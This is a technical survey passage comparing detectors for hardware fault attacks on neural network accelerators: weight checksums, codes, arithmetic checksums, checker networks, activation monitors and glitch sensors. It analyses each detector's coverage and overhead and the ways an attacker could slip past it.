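Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes of storage. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that hashing seven layers of ResNet-18 adds 0.01% to inference time. Li and colleagues report 1.83% for *RADAR*, but the two percentages have different baselines. One inference took 20.9 seconds on Javaheripi and Koushanfar's processor and 3.3 seconds on the one that Li and colleagues simulated. On the GPU of Javaheripi and Koushanfar's board, where an inference took about 0.2 seconds, hashing two layers would add 0.35%.

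### Codes that make flips visible

The previous two detectors keep a separate record of what the weights should be. In *DeepNcode* (2024), Velčický, Breier and colleagues instead store each weight as a longer bit pattern, so that most flips produce a pattern that doesn't represent any weight. One of their codes stores a 4-bit weight in 7 bits. It uses only 16 of the 128 possible patterns, and any two of those differ in at least three bits, so the detector always catches one or two flips in the same weight.

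The encoding also assigns bit patterns so that the changes attackers favour need the most flips. In ordinary storage, a single flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). In the 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, so the same change takes seven flips. Across three attacks, the average number of flips rose by a factor of 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights.

Velčický and colleagues calculated these factors from the weight changes in attacks on unprotected models. An attacker who knew the code could look for changes that need fewer flips. For example, turning 0 into −8 takes seven flips in the 7-bit code, but turning it into −7 takes only three and does nearly as much damage. The guaranteed increase is closer to threefold.

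The code increases the memory needed for the weights by 50% to 125%. Decoding before every inference would take about 37% as long as the inference itself, so the paper suggests decoding less often. Its claim that regular decoding could detect 100% of attacks is based on how slowly Rowhammer flips bits, not on the paper's own measurements.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the top bits of the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. It avoids the extra memory by hiding the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. A secret key determines how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a block of the code. In one test, 500 bit flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced ResNet-18 to 10.1% accuracy on ten classes, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. Accuracy also stayed within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of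 bits flipped at random.

That last result depends on the flips staying within the protected layers. In its stronger version, the code can correct 12 errors in a block of 48 weight bits and 88 hidden check bits. If 12% of the weight bits flip and the check bits stay intact, a block has about six errors. If the check bits flip at the same rate, it has about 16, more than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues assume that no bits flip in the layers holding the check bits. A Rowhammer attacker targeting sensitive weights may well leave those layers alone, but an attacker firing a pulse at the memory has no reason to avoid them.

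### Cryptographic tags

A cryptographic tag requires the fewest assumptions about the attack. The owner computes a tag of, say, 128 bits from the weights and a secret key. An attacker without the key has about one chance in $2^{128}$ of changing the weights so that they still match the tag, regardless of which bits change or how many.

The overhead depends on how much data each tag covers. One tag per 512 weights would take up 64 times as much space as *RADAR*'s signatures, or about 358 KB for ResNet-18. One tag per layer would need almost no space, but the accelerator would have to read the whole layer before it could verify the first weight.

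Li and colleagues measured a general-purpose check, a 13-bit CRC for each group of 512 weights in ResNet-18. It took up 36.4 KB and added 9.7% to the running time. A cryptographic tag would probably add more overhead in software, though dedicated hardware could change the comparison. Unlike a tag, a CRC has no key, so an attacker who can flip enough bits can choose a combination that leaves the CRC unchanged.

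### What happens when corruption is large

An electromagnetic pulse that changes two million bits does not pick out top bits or sensitive layers. Suppose it scrambles a group of weights so thoroughly that the new signature is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. One of these matches the stored signature, so *RADAR* misses the group with probability 1/4. If $m$ groups are corrupted independently, the probability that none of them raises an alarm is

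$$P_{\text{miss}} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^m = 4^{-m}$$

For ten groups, this is about one in a million. In an 8-bit model, each 4 MB chunk in the experiment by Breier and colleagues would hold 8,192 groups of 512 weights, and interleaving would spread a patch of damage over many of those groups.

The same reasoning gives a figure for each of the other checks. The table compares the checks on a thoroughly scrambled unit and on a single bit flipped at a random position, and lists the storage each would need for ResNet-18.

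| Check | Unit | Chance of missing a scrambled unit | Chance of missing one random flip | Extra storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RADAR* | 512 weights | 1/4 | About 3/4 | 5.6 KB |
| *HASHTAG*, hashed layer | One layer | 1/256 | 0 | 0.5 KB for two layers |
| *HASHTAG*, other layers | One layer | 1 | 1 | None |
| *DeepNcode*, 12-bit code | One weight | 1/16 | 0 | About 5.8 MB |
| 13-bit CRC | 512 weights | 1/8,192 | 0 | 36.4 KB |
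| 128-bit tag | 512 weights | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-128}$ | About 358 KB |

*RADAR* has the weakest check per unit in the table, but it covers every 8-bit weight. Coverage matters more than the strength of each check when the damage is large and its location is unknown. If a pulse corrupted only unhashed layers, *HASHTAG* would miss it, but *RADAR* would almost certainly detect it.

*RADAR*'s repair would work much less well, because about a quarter of the scrambled groups would keep their corrupted weights and the processor would set the rest to zero. Alarms in many groups at once are therefore a reason to reload the model.

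#### Why this is still an inference

The experiments on *RADAR*, *HASHTAG* and *DeepNcode* used bit-flip attacks but no electromagnetic pulses. Velčický and colleagues say the *DeepNcode* code protects against any injection technique, including pulses, but their only evidence is the calculated flip counts.

The calculation above assumes that corrupted weights behave like random numbers, but some of the corrupted memory rows that Breier and colleagues recorded contained a single repeated byte. If one byte filled a whole group of 512 weights, the plain sum would always be a multiple of 512 and the signature would be 00. The detector would miss every group whose correct signature was also 00. That might still be about a quarter of the groups, but the misses would no longer be independent.

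Repeated bytes could matter even more for *DeepNcode*. Its 8-bit code for 4-bit weights uses 11111111 for −8 and 00000000 for 0, so a row filled with either byte would decode without an error. A row filled with 11111110 would produce a decoding error at every weight. Both 11111111 and 11111110 appeared in the corrupted memories.

A pulse aimed at a working chip could also disturb the stored signatures or the circuit that compares them. Changed signatures would mostly cause false alarms, but if the circuit skipped a comparison, the detector would miss the attack.

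Part of this would be easy to test. Breier and colleagues read back the memory after every pulse, so someone could run the detectors on those 352 corrupted models without firing more pulses. This would measure how much of the corruption the detectors catch, but not whether the checker itself survives a pulse.

*BARE-AI*, which uses performance monitors rather than a checksum, does include a test across attacks. It lists a score of 93.8 for progressive bit search paired with random flips, which seems to mean that the detector was calibrated on one attack and tested on the other. Both attacks change stored bits, so the result does not extend to pulses or glitches.

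### Corruption after the check

A matching signature shows only that the weights were intact when the detector read them. Velčický and colleagues accept a delay between checks because Rowhammer is slow. For a 4-bit ResNet-20, they suggest decoding once every 1,000 inferences, or roughly every 0.8 seconds, and estimate that the quickest attack would take more than 11 seconds. They seem to have multiplied the attack's 36 flips by their quoted speed of 0.31 bits per second instead of dividing. Dividing gives nearly two minutes, so the margin against Rowhammer at that speed is even larger than they claim.

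A pulse does all its damage at once, so the network could return up to 1,000 wrong answers before the next check. Systems that check a model only when they load it would miss any later corruption until the next load, and a pulse can corrupt a loaded model even while it sits idle, as happened on the Neural Compute Stick 2.

*RADAR* narrows this gap by checking weights each time they arrive from DRAM. Li and colleagues point out that the relative overhead falls when the processor loads each piece of the model once and uses it for a batch of inputs. But the checked copy then stays longer in an on-chip buffer, where nothing checks it again. A check on arrival could also catch the duplicated packets in the *Deep-Dup* attack, because the wrong weights would usually give the group a different signature.

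Rahaman and colleagues check weights even closer to the computation, on the wires that carry them into the multiply-accumulate units. On an 8 × 8 systolic array, their circuit detects every single-bit flip, adds 0.41% to the chip area and causes no delay. A weight can still change after the check. If the array's units hold their weights in place, a flip in a weight register would affect every product until the next weight arrived.

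### Biases, code and arithmetic outside the check

Extending *HASHTAG* to all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would take about 5.4 KB, roughly as much as *RADAR* needs. Time is the bigger obstacle because each step of the hash depends on the result of the previous one. Hardware therefore cannot split the work on one layer between parallel circuits, whereas it can easily add up many weights at once.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* argues that most defences for stored parameters cover only the weights and leave out the biases. It also argues that *RADAR* and *HASHTAG* would miss CoarseHammer because they protect the bits or layers that a bit search would choose. The researchers inferred this from the two detectors' designs and did not run either one.

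Biases take up so little memory that checking them should add little overhead, but *RADAR*'s sum would have to change first. Its signature depends only on the remainder after dividing the sum by 512. Flipping bit 20 of a bias, for example, changes the sum by a multiple of 512, so the signature would stay the same. Hashing the biases byte by byte would catch any single bit flip.

#### Attacks on the checker's own code

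Attackers can also target a detector that runs as software. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack on compiler-generated network code that needed 1.4 bit flips on average, while earlier attacks on weights needed 12 to 24. The compiler would put a detector's checksum routine in the same vulnerable code.

*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single bit flip can disable such a routine. In one example, the flip turns an instruction that copies a number into one that ends the function early, so the processor never reaches a comparison placed after it. The researchers also flipped every code bit of 13 compiled networks, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the bits were each enough to reduce the network to random guessing.

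In Chen and colleagues' defence, the detector needs a correct code checksum to work. It tests whether the network's internal decisions look normal, using numbers that the compiler stores in scrambled form with the checksum as the key. If someone changes the code, the checksum is wrong, so the numbers are unscrambled incorrectly and the test raises an alarm. They report that this stopped 97.51% of attacks on code and weights, including attacks by people who knew the design, and added 2.47% to the running time.

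This protection applies only to compiled networks, not to the many models that run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch. The evaluation covered bit flips. A glitch that makes the processor skip an instruction leaves the stored code unchanged, so the checksum would still match and detection would depend on whether the network's internal decisions looked abnormal. On an accelerator, a cryptographic tag could cover the instructions, configuration registers and DMA descriptors along with the weights, if the hardware let the checker read them.

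Weight checks do not detect faults in the arithmetic, such as those from clock glitches, however often the checks run. Detecting those faults requires checking the results of the arithmetic.

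## Detectors that check the computation or its output

The simplest way to check a result is to compute it twice and compare the two results, which doubles the work. Other detectors do less work by testing a property that correct results must have, or by comparing only part of the output.

### Arithmetic checksums

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix products, which are cheap to check. Let $A$ hold the activations, $B$ the weights, and let $e$ be a column of ones, so that multiplying by $e$ adds up each row. Then

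$$(AB)\,e = A\,(B\,e)$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished result. The right side adds up each row of the weights before multiplying, which takes only one extra column of multiplications, or about 0.8% more for a weight matrix with 128 columns. This technique is usually called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

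The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the result should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The table shows what happens if a glitch changes the sum 22 to 30, or if an attacker flips the top bit of the weight 8, which turns it into −120.

| Fault | Rows of the result | Actual row sums | Expected row sums | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (19, 22), (43, 50) | 41, 93 | 41, 93 | Match |
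| The sum 22 becomes 30 | (19, 30), (43, 50) | 49, 93 | 41, 93 | Alarm |
| The weight 8 becomes −120 before the accelerator adds up the weights | (19, −234), (43, −462) | −215, −419 | −215, −419 | Match (missed) |
| The same weight changes after the owner has added up the weights | (19, −234), (43, −462) | −215, −419 | 41, 93 | Alarm |

The corrupted weight goes undetected in the third case because both sides of the equation use it. Weights do not change during inference, so the owner can add them up in advance and store the totals safely, as in the fourth case. The arithmetic checksum then also works as a simple weight checksum, although it would still miss two changes that cancel within a row.

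A detector cannot compute a checksum of the activations in advance, because they depend on the network's input. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026), which applies the technique to low-voltage radio processing, derives the expected checksum from the inputs to each operation, so the check misses any activation that was already wrong before the operation began.

The layout of the hardware also affects which faults a checksum detects. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) adds a column of processing elements for the weight checksums on the right of the array and a row of adders at the bottom. If activations enter from the left and a fault corrupts one halfway across, the columns to the left of the fault have used the correct value but the checksum column uses the wrong one, so the sums will normally disagree. If the fault occurs before the first column,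 every column uses the same wrong value and the check passes.

#### Correcting instead of recomputing

A second checksum can show which result is wrong. *V-ABFT* (2026) multiplies each result by a weight that depends on its column before adding up the row. If those weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, an error of 8 in column 2 shifts the plain sum by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. The ratio, 2, is the column number, so the accelerator can subtract 8 from that result without recomputing the product.

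This method assumes at most one error per row. Errors of 8 in columns 1 and 3 shift the two sums by 16 and 32, so the ratio again points to column 2. Subtracting 16 there makes both checksums match but leaves the row with three wrong results instead of two. Glitches can corrupt many sums at once, so recomputing is safer than correcting if an attack is possible.

#### Rounding tolerances

With 8-bit weights and activations, the 32-bit sums are exact, so any difference indicates a fault as long as the check comes before the rounding stage. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at almost every step, and the two sides of the equation round different numbers. They can disagree slightly even when nothing is wrong, so *V-ABFT* raises an alarm only if

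$$|s_i - \hat{s}_i| > T_i$$

where $s_i$ is the actual sum of row $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the expected sum and $T_i$ is a tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, rounding causes false alarms. If it is too large, it hides real faults.

The trade-off is severe in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. Numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced two apart, so rounding shifts each one by up to 1. If a check adds up 1,000 rounded results of about 300 each, the rounding error in the total has a standard deviation of about 18. With a tolerance of three standard deviations, or about 55, the check would still raise around three false alarms per 1,000 rows, and it would usually miss a fault that changed one result from 300 to 330. Adding up the results before rounding them would allow a smaller tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) is about false alarms in this format and the faults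 that the checksum misses.

Glitches often corrupt high-order bits, and those errors should usually exceed the tolerance. But any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the rule above, as written, never raises an alarm when the row sum is NaN. Electromagnetic pulses turned more than 1% of 32-bit weights into NaN in the memory experiment by Breier and colleagues, so a floating-point checker needs a separate test for NaN.

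*The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* describes a circuit that also deliberately tolerates some real errors. It repeats a computation only when the size and frequency of the errors threaten a language model's performance on a given task. This avoids unnecessary work when errors are random, but an attacker may need only one wrong answer, which would barely affect average performance.

Another kind of check carries remainders through the computation. In a simplified version that divides by 7, 12 and 15 leave remainders of 5 and 1, so their product must leave a remainder of 5 × 1 = 5. The correct product, 180, passes, but if a bit flip turns it into 148, the remainder is 1 and the check fails. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses several such remainders in a simulated low-voltage accelerator running a language model. When the check fails, the accelerator leaves out the affected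 part of the sum and relies on the model to tolerate the omission. This has much less overhead than correcting the error, but a glitch that corrupted most of the sums in a layer would leave little of that layer usable.

#### Non-linear functions and control faults

The checksum equation holds only for linear operations. ReLU turns 5 and −3 into 5 and 0, which add up to 5, but applied to their sum, 2, it gives 2. The accelerator therefore has to verify the checksum before ReLU, and faults in ReLU, pooling, softmax or the final choice of class go unchecked. A wrong value from one of these steps enters the next layer as an ordinary activation, so that layer's checksum still matches.

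These functions need their own tests, and whether the tests work depends on small details. The softmax countermeasure described earlier, from *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tests whether the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the exponentials of two class scores are 2 and 6, and a glitch ends the loop after the first. The program has then stored 2 and 0, with a total of 2. Dividing the stored values by the total gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1 and pass the test. The countermeasure therefore computes the exponentials again before dividing. Dividing the new values, 2 and 6, by the faulty total of 2 gives 1 and 3, which add up to 4 and fail the test.

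Control faults can produce a result that passes its checksum but comes from the wrong data. If a corrupted DMA descriptor fetches the wrong block of activations, the accelerator multiplies that block correctly and the checksum matches. If a fault skips a whole layer, the previous result and its checksum may both remain in memory and still match. A loop that ends early is easier to catch because the missing results cause a mismatch in the row sums, but only if the check covers the complete layer and runs outside the interrupted loop.

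### A small network that checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li et al., 2020) takes a less exact approach that covers every layer at once. A small checker network classifies the same input as the main network. If both choose the same class, the system accepts it. If they disagree, the main network runs again and the system accepts its second answer, whether or not it matches the checker's.

The checker's size involves a trade-off, since a very small checker disagrees often and causes unnecessary reruns. If $\alpha$ is the checker's width relative to the main network, its arithmetic is roughly $\alpha^2$ times as much. The researchers approximate the share of inputs on which the two agree as $b - a/\alpha$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to a set of trial checkers. The total overhead is then

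$$C(\alpha) = \alpha^2 + 1 - b + \frac{a}{\alpha}$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt[3]{a/2}$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this gives a checker about 11% as wide as the main network. The measured overhead was 9.2%, and 8.4 percentage points of it came from reruns when there was no fault.

The training method also reduces disagreement. The checker learns to reproduce the main network's scores, including its mistakes, so both tend to give the same wrong answer on difficult images.

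Li and colleagues simulated random bit flips and progressive bit search on 8-bit networks to compare the checker with the range check that Li, Hari and colleagues had designed. Coverage in the table is the share of fault-induced wrong answers that each detector flagged, with all wrong answers weighted equally.

| Images | Range check, random flips | Range check, chosen flips | Checker, random flips | Checker, chosen flips | Checker's extra computation |
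| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 9.12% | 44.48% | 75.94% | 97.85% | 9.11% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 3.15% | 0.12% | 94.93% | 99.21% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 13.01% | 98.95% | 80.79% | 99.63% | 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 12.65% | 99.92% | 82.98% | 99.98% | 36.84% |

The range check covered 92.5% of harmful faults in its designers' test. On these 8-bit networks, it caught at most 13% of the wrong answers caused by random bit flips, mainly because 8-bit activations have little room to leave their normal range. It covered between almost none and almost all of the deliberately chosen flips, depending on the network and images.

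The checker did better with flips chosen by an attacker than with random ones. Li and colleagues found that chosen flips cause larger changes inside the network. Random flips more often make the network confuse similar classes, such as dogs and cats, which a small checker is likely to confuse too.

To reduce reruns, the system can treat similar classes as one when comparing answers, so it doesn't detect a fault that turns one merged class into another. The researchers reduce this risk by giving more weight to dangerous confusions. For example, misreading a "Stop" sign as "Yield" may cause a severe accident, whereas the opposite mistake does little harm. An attacker who knew which classes were merged could still target them.

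#### The second answer

The rerun is *DeepDyve*'s weakest point. Li and colleagues assume that the same transient fault will not occur in two consecutive runs, and they note that Rowhammer takes minutes to prepare. But Rowhammer does not have to flip the bit again, because the flip stays in memory. The main network would rerun with the same corrupted weights and repeat its wrong answer, which the system would accept. The high coverage of chosen flips therefore measures how often the checker detects a problem, and is little evidence that the system recovers.

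The networks also disagree on 8.4% of undamaged CIFAR-10 images, so a second disagreement does not prove that the weights are corrupt either. The disagreement rate over many images would be more informative. If bit flips reduced the main network to guessing among ten classes, the two networks would disagree about 90% of the time, and the system could reload the model.

Clock glitches pose a different problem because an attacker can repeat them quickly. An attacker who glitched both the first run and the rerun could get a wrong answer accepted without touching the checker. An attacker could also make both networks produce the same wrong answer. For random faults in both networks, Li and colleagues put the chance that two faulty outputs match at 8.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.49% on Tiny ImageNet. Those figures do not apply to the softmax glitch, which forces the answer to class 0 regardless of the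 network.

### Neuron activations and reference outputs

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht et al., 2021) describes two detectors developed at TU Delft that need no second network. The Δ-detector runs a stored reference image through the network, compares all 1,000 output probabilities with values recorded earlier, and raises an alarm if any differ. An undamaged network gives the same output every time, so there should be no false alarms, but the detector can only catch faults that are present while the reference image is running.

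The Σ-detector works on ordinary inputs. In each layer, it measures the share of neurons with an output above zero. If 100,000 of the 290,400 neurons in AlexNet's first layer are active, for example, the share is 0.344. The detector raises a warning for layer $i$ when

$$|a_i - \mu_i| > d\,\sigma_i$$

where $a_i$ is the measured share, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on fault-free images, and $d$ sets the tolerance. One warning was enough for an alarm in the best settings. Errors spread as they pass through the network and disturb later layers most, so faults near the output are harder to detect.

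#### What "above 96%" counts

Köylü and colleagues report coverage "typically above 96%" for both detectors. They injected one, five or ten random faults into the weights and biases of AlexNet, VGG and GoogleNet, and ran each test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They made all the faults by changing bits or whole bytes in software, not with a glitch, a pulse or an actual Rowhammer attack.

The researchers left out faults in activation functions and intermediate results, arguing that most would have the same effect as faults in weights and biases. Both kinds of fault may produce the same wrong answer, but a transient fault in an intermediate result disappears before the Δ-detector's next check, while a changed weight remains.

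Their coverage figure also counts a missed fault as a success if it did not change the answer. For the Σ-detector at its best setting, the table separates these misses from detected faults, based on the network's top answer. The last column gives the share of harmful faults that the detector caught.

| Network | Faults per run | Reported coverage | Score with no detector | Wrong answers that the detector caught |
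| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| AlexNet | 10 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| VGG | 1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| VGG | 10 | 96.9% | 83.6% | 133 of 164 (81%) |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 99.7% | 97.0% | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 98.5% | 76.2% | 223 of 238 (94%) |

In Köylü and colleagues' data, the detector catches a fault that affects the answer 53% to 94% of the time, although they write that it does so at least 96% of the time. The rates for single faults are based on very few wrong answers. With one fault in AlexNet, the detector raised an alarm in 3.6% of runs, compared with 1.6% when there was no fault.

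The Δ-detector caught every fault that changed the answer in all but one of the tests. However, the experiment seems to have used each image as its own reference, comparing its faulty output with its correct output. If so, any fault that changed the answer necessarily changed the output being checked. In practice the reference image would differ from the camera image, and a fault could affect one without affecting the other.

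#### Combining the two

The Δ-detector nearly doubles the running time in software if it runs after every inference, while the Σ-detector adds less than 2%. Köylü and colleagues suggest running the Δ-detector only when the Σ-detector raises an alarm, and trusting the alarm only if both detectors raise one. That removes false alarms, but it would also dismiss a correct alarm about a glitch, because the fault would be gone by the time the Δ-detector ran its reference image. They also suggest using the Σ-detector to detect transient faults and running the Δ-detector at regular intervals to find persistent ones, which suits a mixture of attacks better. They did not test either combination.

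Both detectors also need protected storage. For example, the Σ-detector could never raise an alarm if an attacker set the number of warnings it requires above the number of layers.

### Reference images on the Neural Compute Stick 2

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* recommends running reference images periodically to detect lasting collapses but does not measure this test's coverage. The simplest version checks only the class that the stick returns.

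The 22 collapses that the researchers recorded in full allow an estimate. In 10 of them, about 23% of predictions still matched those of the undamaged model. A single reference image would therefore miss such a collapse about 23% of the time. If $q$ is the share of matching predictions and each of $k$ images gives an independent result, then

$$P_{\text{miss}} = q^k$$

so three images would miss $0.23^3$, or about 1.2%.

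In the other 12 collapses, the stick assigned every image to a single class. Checking one reference image would miss this only if the image belonged to that class, a chance of about 1 in 1,000. With two images from different classes, the stick would misclassify at least one. Across all 22 collapses, checking one image would miss roughly 10%, and checking three would miss about 0.6%.

The independence assumption is probably optimistic. If half of the partial collapses left 40% of predictions intact and the other half left 6%, the average would still be 23%, but three reference images would miss 3.2% of the partial collapses instead of 1.2%. A partly collapsed network also predicts some classes more often than others, and the most common class makes up about 8% of its answers, so the reference images should come from different classes.

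#### Faults that change almost nothing

Some pulses caused lasting faults that changed only one or two of 512 predictions. Checking a single reference image would reveal such a fault 0.2% to 0.4% of the time. The owner would need roughly 590 to 1,180 images for a 90% chance of detection, which is far too many for a frequent check.

Comparing all the output scores should work much better than comparing only the class, as the stick's researchers also suggest. In Köylü and colleagues' tests, a single random fault changed the top answer in 2% to 3.5% of runs, but at least one output probability in 64% to 84%. An exact comparison only works if the undamaged device always returns the same scores for the same image. Otherwise the check needs a tolerance, which would miss some faults that change the scores only slightly.

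The interval between checks determines how many wrong answers get through. A camera that classifies ten images a second and runs three reference images every minute would use 0.5% of its capacity on the check, and could return about 600 wrong answers before the check detected a collapse in accuracy. The check would miss a transient fault that began and ended between runs. The reference images should also stay secret, since a bit-flip attacker who had them could look for flips that leave their results unchanged.

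### Doing the computation twice

For faults that change only a few predictions, the researchers who studied the stick recommend comparing the answers of two accelerators or taking a majority vote among three. Separate devices have separate memories, so this can reveal a corrupted model as well as a calculation error. Running the same model twice on one device is cheaper but cannot reveal corrupted weights, because both runs use the same weights.

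Hommes and colleagues tested a form of duplication that adds random numbers. To protect the copying of a byte $x$ on a microcontroller, the program loads $x$ twice and computes

$$x_1 = (x + r_1) - r_1, \qquad x_2 = (x + r_2) - r_2$$

with two different random numbers. It raises an alarm if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. It then stores the byte, reads it back and compares again, because a pulse can also disturb the storing step.

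The researchers fired 500 electromagnetic pulses at the protected copy. The program flagged 107 of them (21.4%), and none produced a successful fault. On an unprotected copy, 34.3% of pulses had the intended effect. The result is encouraging, but with only 500 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The researchers aimed the pulses at one fixed moment, so the test did not cover faults elsewhere in the routine.

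Hommes and colleagues assume that a fault hits only one of the two copies. The random numbers help against some double faults but not all. Let $x$ be 73, $r_1$ be 20 and $r_2$ be 50. If faults set both masked sums, $x + r_1$ and $x + r_2$, to zero, subtracting the random numbers gives −20 and −50, and the comparison detects the mismatch. If faults set $x$ to zero while the program loads it, both results are zero and the comparison passes. An attacker could also corrupt one copy and skip the comparison. The researchers could not fire two strong pulses close enough together with their equipment, but they expect that an attacker with more suitable equipment could.

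The same idea works for a multiply-accumulate operation, since

$$ab + c = \big((a + r)\,b + c\big) - rb$$

This version has much higher overhead. It replaces one instruction with ten and uses eight registers instead of four, which the researchers expect to slow the model by about a factor of ten. They examined it only in simulation, where they found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to defeat it.

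On an accelerator, whether the single-copy assumption holds would depend on the type of fault. A pulse from a small coil might well hit only one of two distant circuits, but a voltage glitch affects everything on the same supply. Running the copies at different times would help against a brief glitch, but it would slow the computation.

### Backdoors that only a fault can trigger

Hommes and colleagues also tested whether existing backdoor detectors could find their fault-triggered backdoors. Most of these detectors look for a trigger in the input, such as one altered pixel, but a fault inside the network leaves the input image unchanged.

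The table shows how many of four detectors caught each backdoor in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that makes the network assign every image to one class. STRIP overlays an incoming image with others and checks whether the network's answer stays suspiciously constant. Activation Clustering looks for separate groups among a network's internal responses, and ABS (artificial brain stimulation) stimulates individual neurons to find any that force a particular class.

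| Location of the trigger | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel of the input | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The deeper the trigger is in the network, the harder it is to find a change to the image that has the same effect. Neural Cleanse missed the triggers in the second layer and sometimes flagged an unrelated class instead. The researchers also adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its test. This version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly all clean images.

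A detector that checks the computation could catch the fault itself, depending on where the pulse hits. An arithmetic checksum should flag a wrong multiply-accumulate result if the check comes before rounding. It would miss a value that changes while the processor copies it to the next layer, because the next checksum would use the changed value. A range check for the whole layer could also miss the changed value, since the trigger value in the convolutional layers was 127, a legitimate 8-bit number. *DeepDyve*'s small network would probably output a different class from the one the attacker chose, because a fault in the main network's intermediate values does not affect the checker. The rerun would then give the correct answer unless the attacker triggered the backdoor again. That may take several attempts, since only 13% of pulses produced the required value in the attack on the multiply-accumulate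 instruction.

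## Sensors that detect the glitch or pulse itself

Checks on the computation can miss a value that changes after one check and before the next. A sensor responds to the disturbance instead of the data, so it can raise an alarm whether a glitch corrupts a multiplication result, an instruction or the final choice among the class scores. But it also raises alarms about harmless glitches and misses any disturbance that barely reaches the sensor circuit.

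### The guard delay

A delay-based detector contains a chain of gates that slows down when the supply voltage drops, just as the logic does. Designers make the chain's delay, known as the guard delay, slightly longer than the slowest path through the logic but shorter than the clock period:

$$t_{\text{path}} < t_{\text{guard}} < T_{\text{clk}}$$

Here $t_{\text{path}}$ is the total time the slowest path needs, including the setup time and the other small terms in the setup-time condition.

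The chain delays a copy of the clock signal by an interval called the guard delay. Whenever a delayed tick comes out, a register stores the level of the original clock. The clock is normally in the low half of its period by then, so the register stores 0. If a voltage drop makes the guard delay longer than the clock period, or a clock glitch makes the period shorter than the guard delay, the next tick has already begun and the clock is high. The register then stores 1, which is the alarm.

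In the earlier timing example, the clock period was 5.0 ns, the slowest path needed 4.7 ns, and a 10% voltage drop slowed the logic by 15%. Suppose the guard delay is 4.8 ns and the slowdown is proportional to the voltage drop.

| Drop at the arithmetic | Drop at the sensor | Time the slowest path needs | Guard delay | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 4.70 ns | 4.80 ns | Normal operation |
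| 3% | 3% | 4.90 ns | 5.02 ns | Alarm, no fault |
| 10% | 10% | 5.36 ns | 5.52 ns | Alarm and fault |
| 10% | 2% | 5.36 ns | 4.94 ns | Fault, no alarm |

If the voltage drops equally everywhere, the alarm trips at a drop of about 2.8% and the logic fails at about 4.5%. But a sudden deep glitch can trip the alarm and cause a fault in the same clock cycle, so the system still has to discard the result.

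In the last row of the table, a local disturbance makes the arithmetic fail, but too little of the voltage drop reaches the sensor to trigger an alarm. Weaker pulses can be harder to detect because a larger share of the drop must reach the sensor. When the drop at the arithmetic circuits is 10%, the sensor trips if at least 28% of that drop reaches it. When the drop is 4.5%, just enough to cause a fault, about 61% must reach it.

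### The 2014 FPGA test

*Efficiency of a Glitch Detector against Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (Zussa, Dehbaoui and colleagues, 2014) tested one delay-based detector against clock glitches, supply glitches and electromagnetic pulses. The target was an AES encryption circuit on an FPGA, not a neural network.

The first tests used several thousand clock glitches that made one clock period progressively shorter while the circuit encrypted random data. The alarm always tripped at a milder glitch than the one that caused the first fault. The same happened with progressively deeper supply voltage glitches. Both kinds of glitch affect the whole chip, so one detector was enough.

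The clock-glitch result may not apply to an attacker who designs glitches to evade the detector. Askeland, Nikova and Nikov (2024), in *Who Watches the Watchers*, examined three published detectors of timing violations and found four attacks with high-speed clock glitches that caused faults without an alarm, which they confirmed on FPGAs. The circuit that Zussa and colleagues used could have a similar weakness, because its register samples the clock at only one moment, and a very short clock pulse that ends before then could leave the register at 0.

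#### One detector against electromagnetic pulses

In the pulse tests, the researchers moved a coil across a grid of 1,296 positions over and around the chip and fired 20 pulses at each. One detector raised 7,308 alarms. It missed 80 of the 1,935 faults the pulses caused, a coverage of 95.9%.

Despite that average, coverage was zero at several positions, where every pulse caused a fault and none raised the alarm. An attacker who knew about those positions could target only them to avoid detection.

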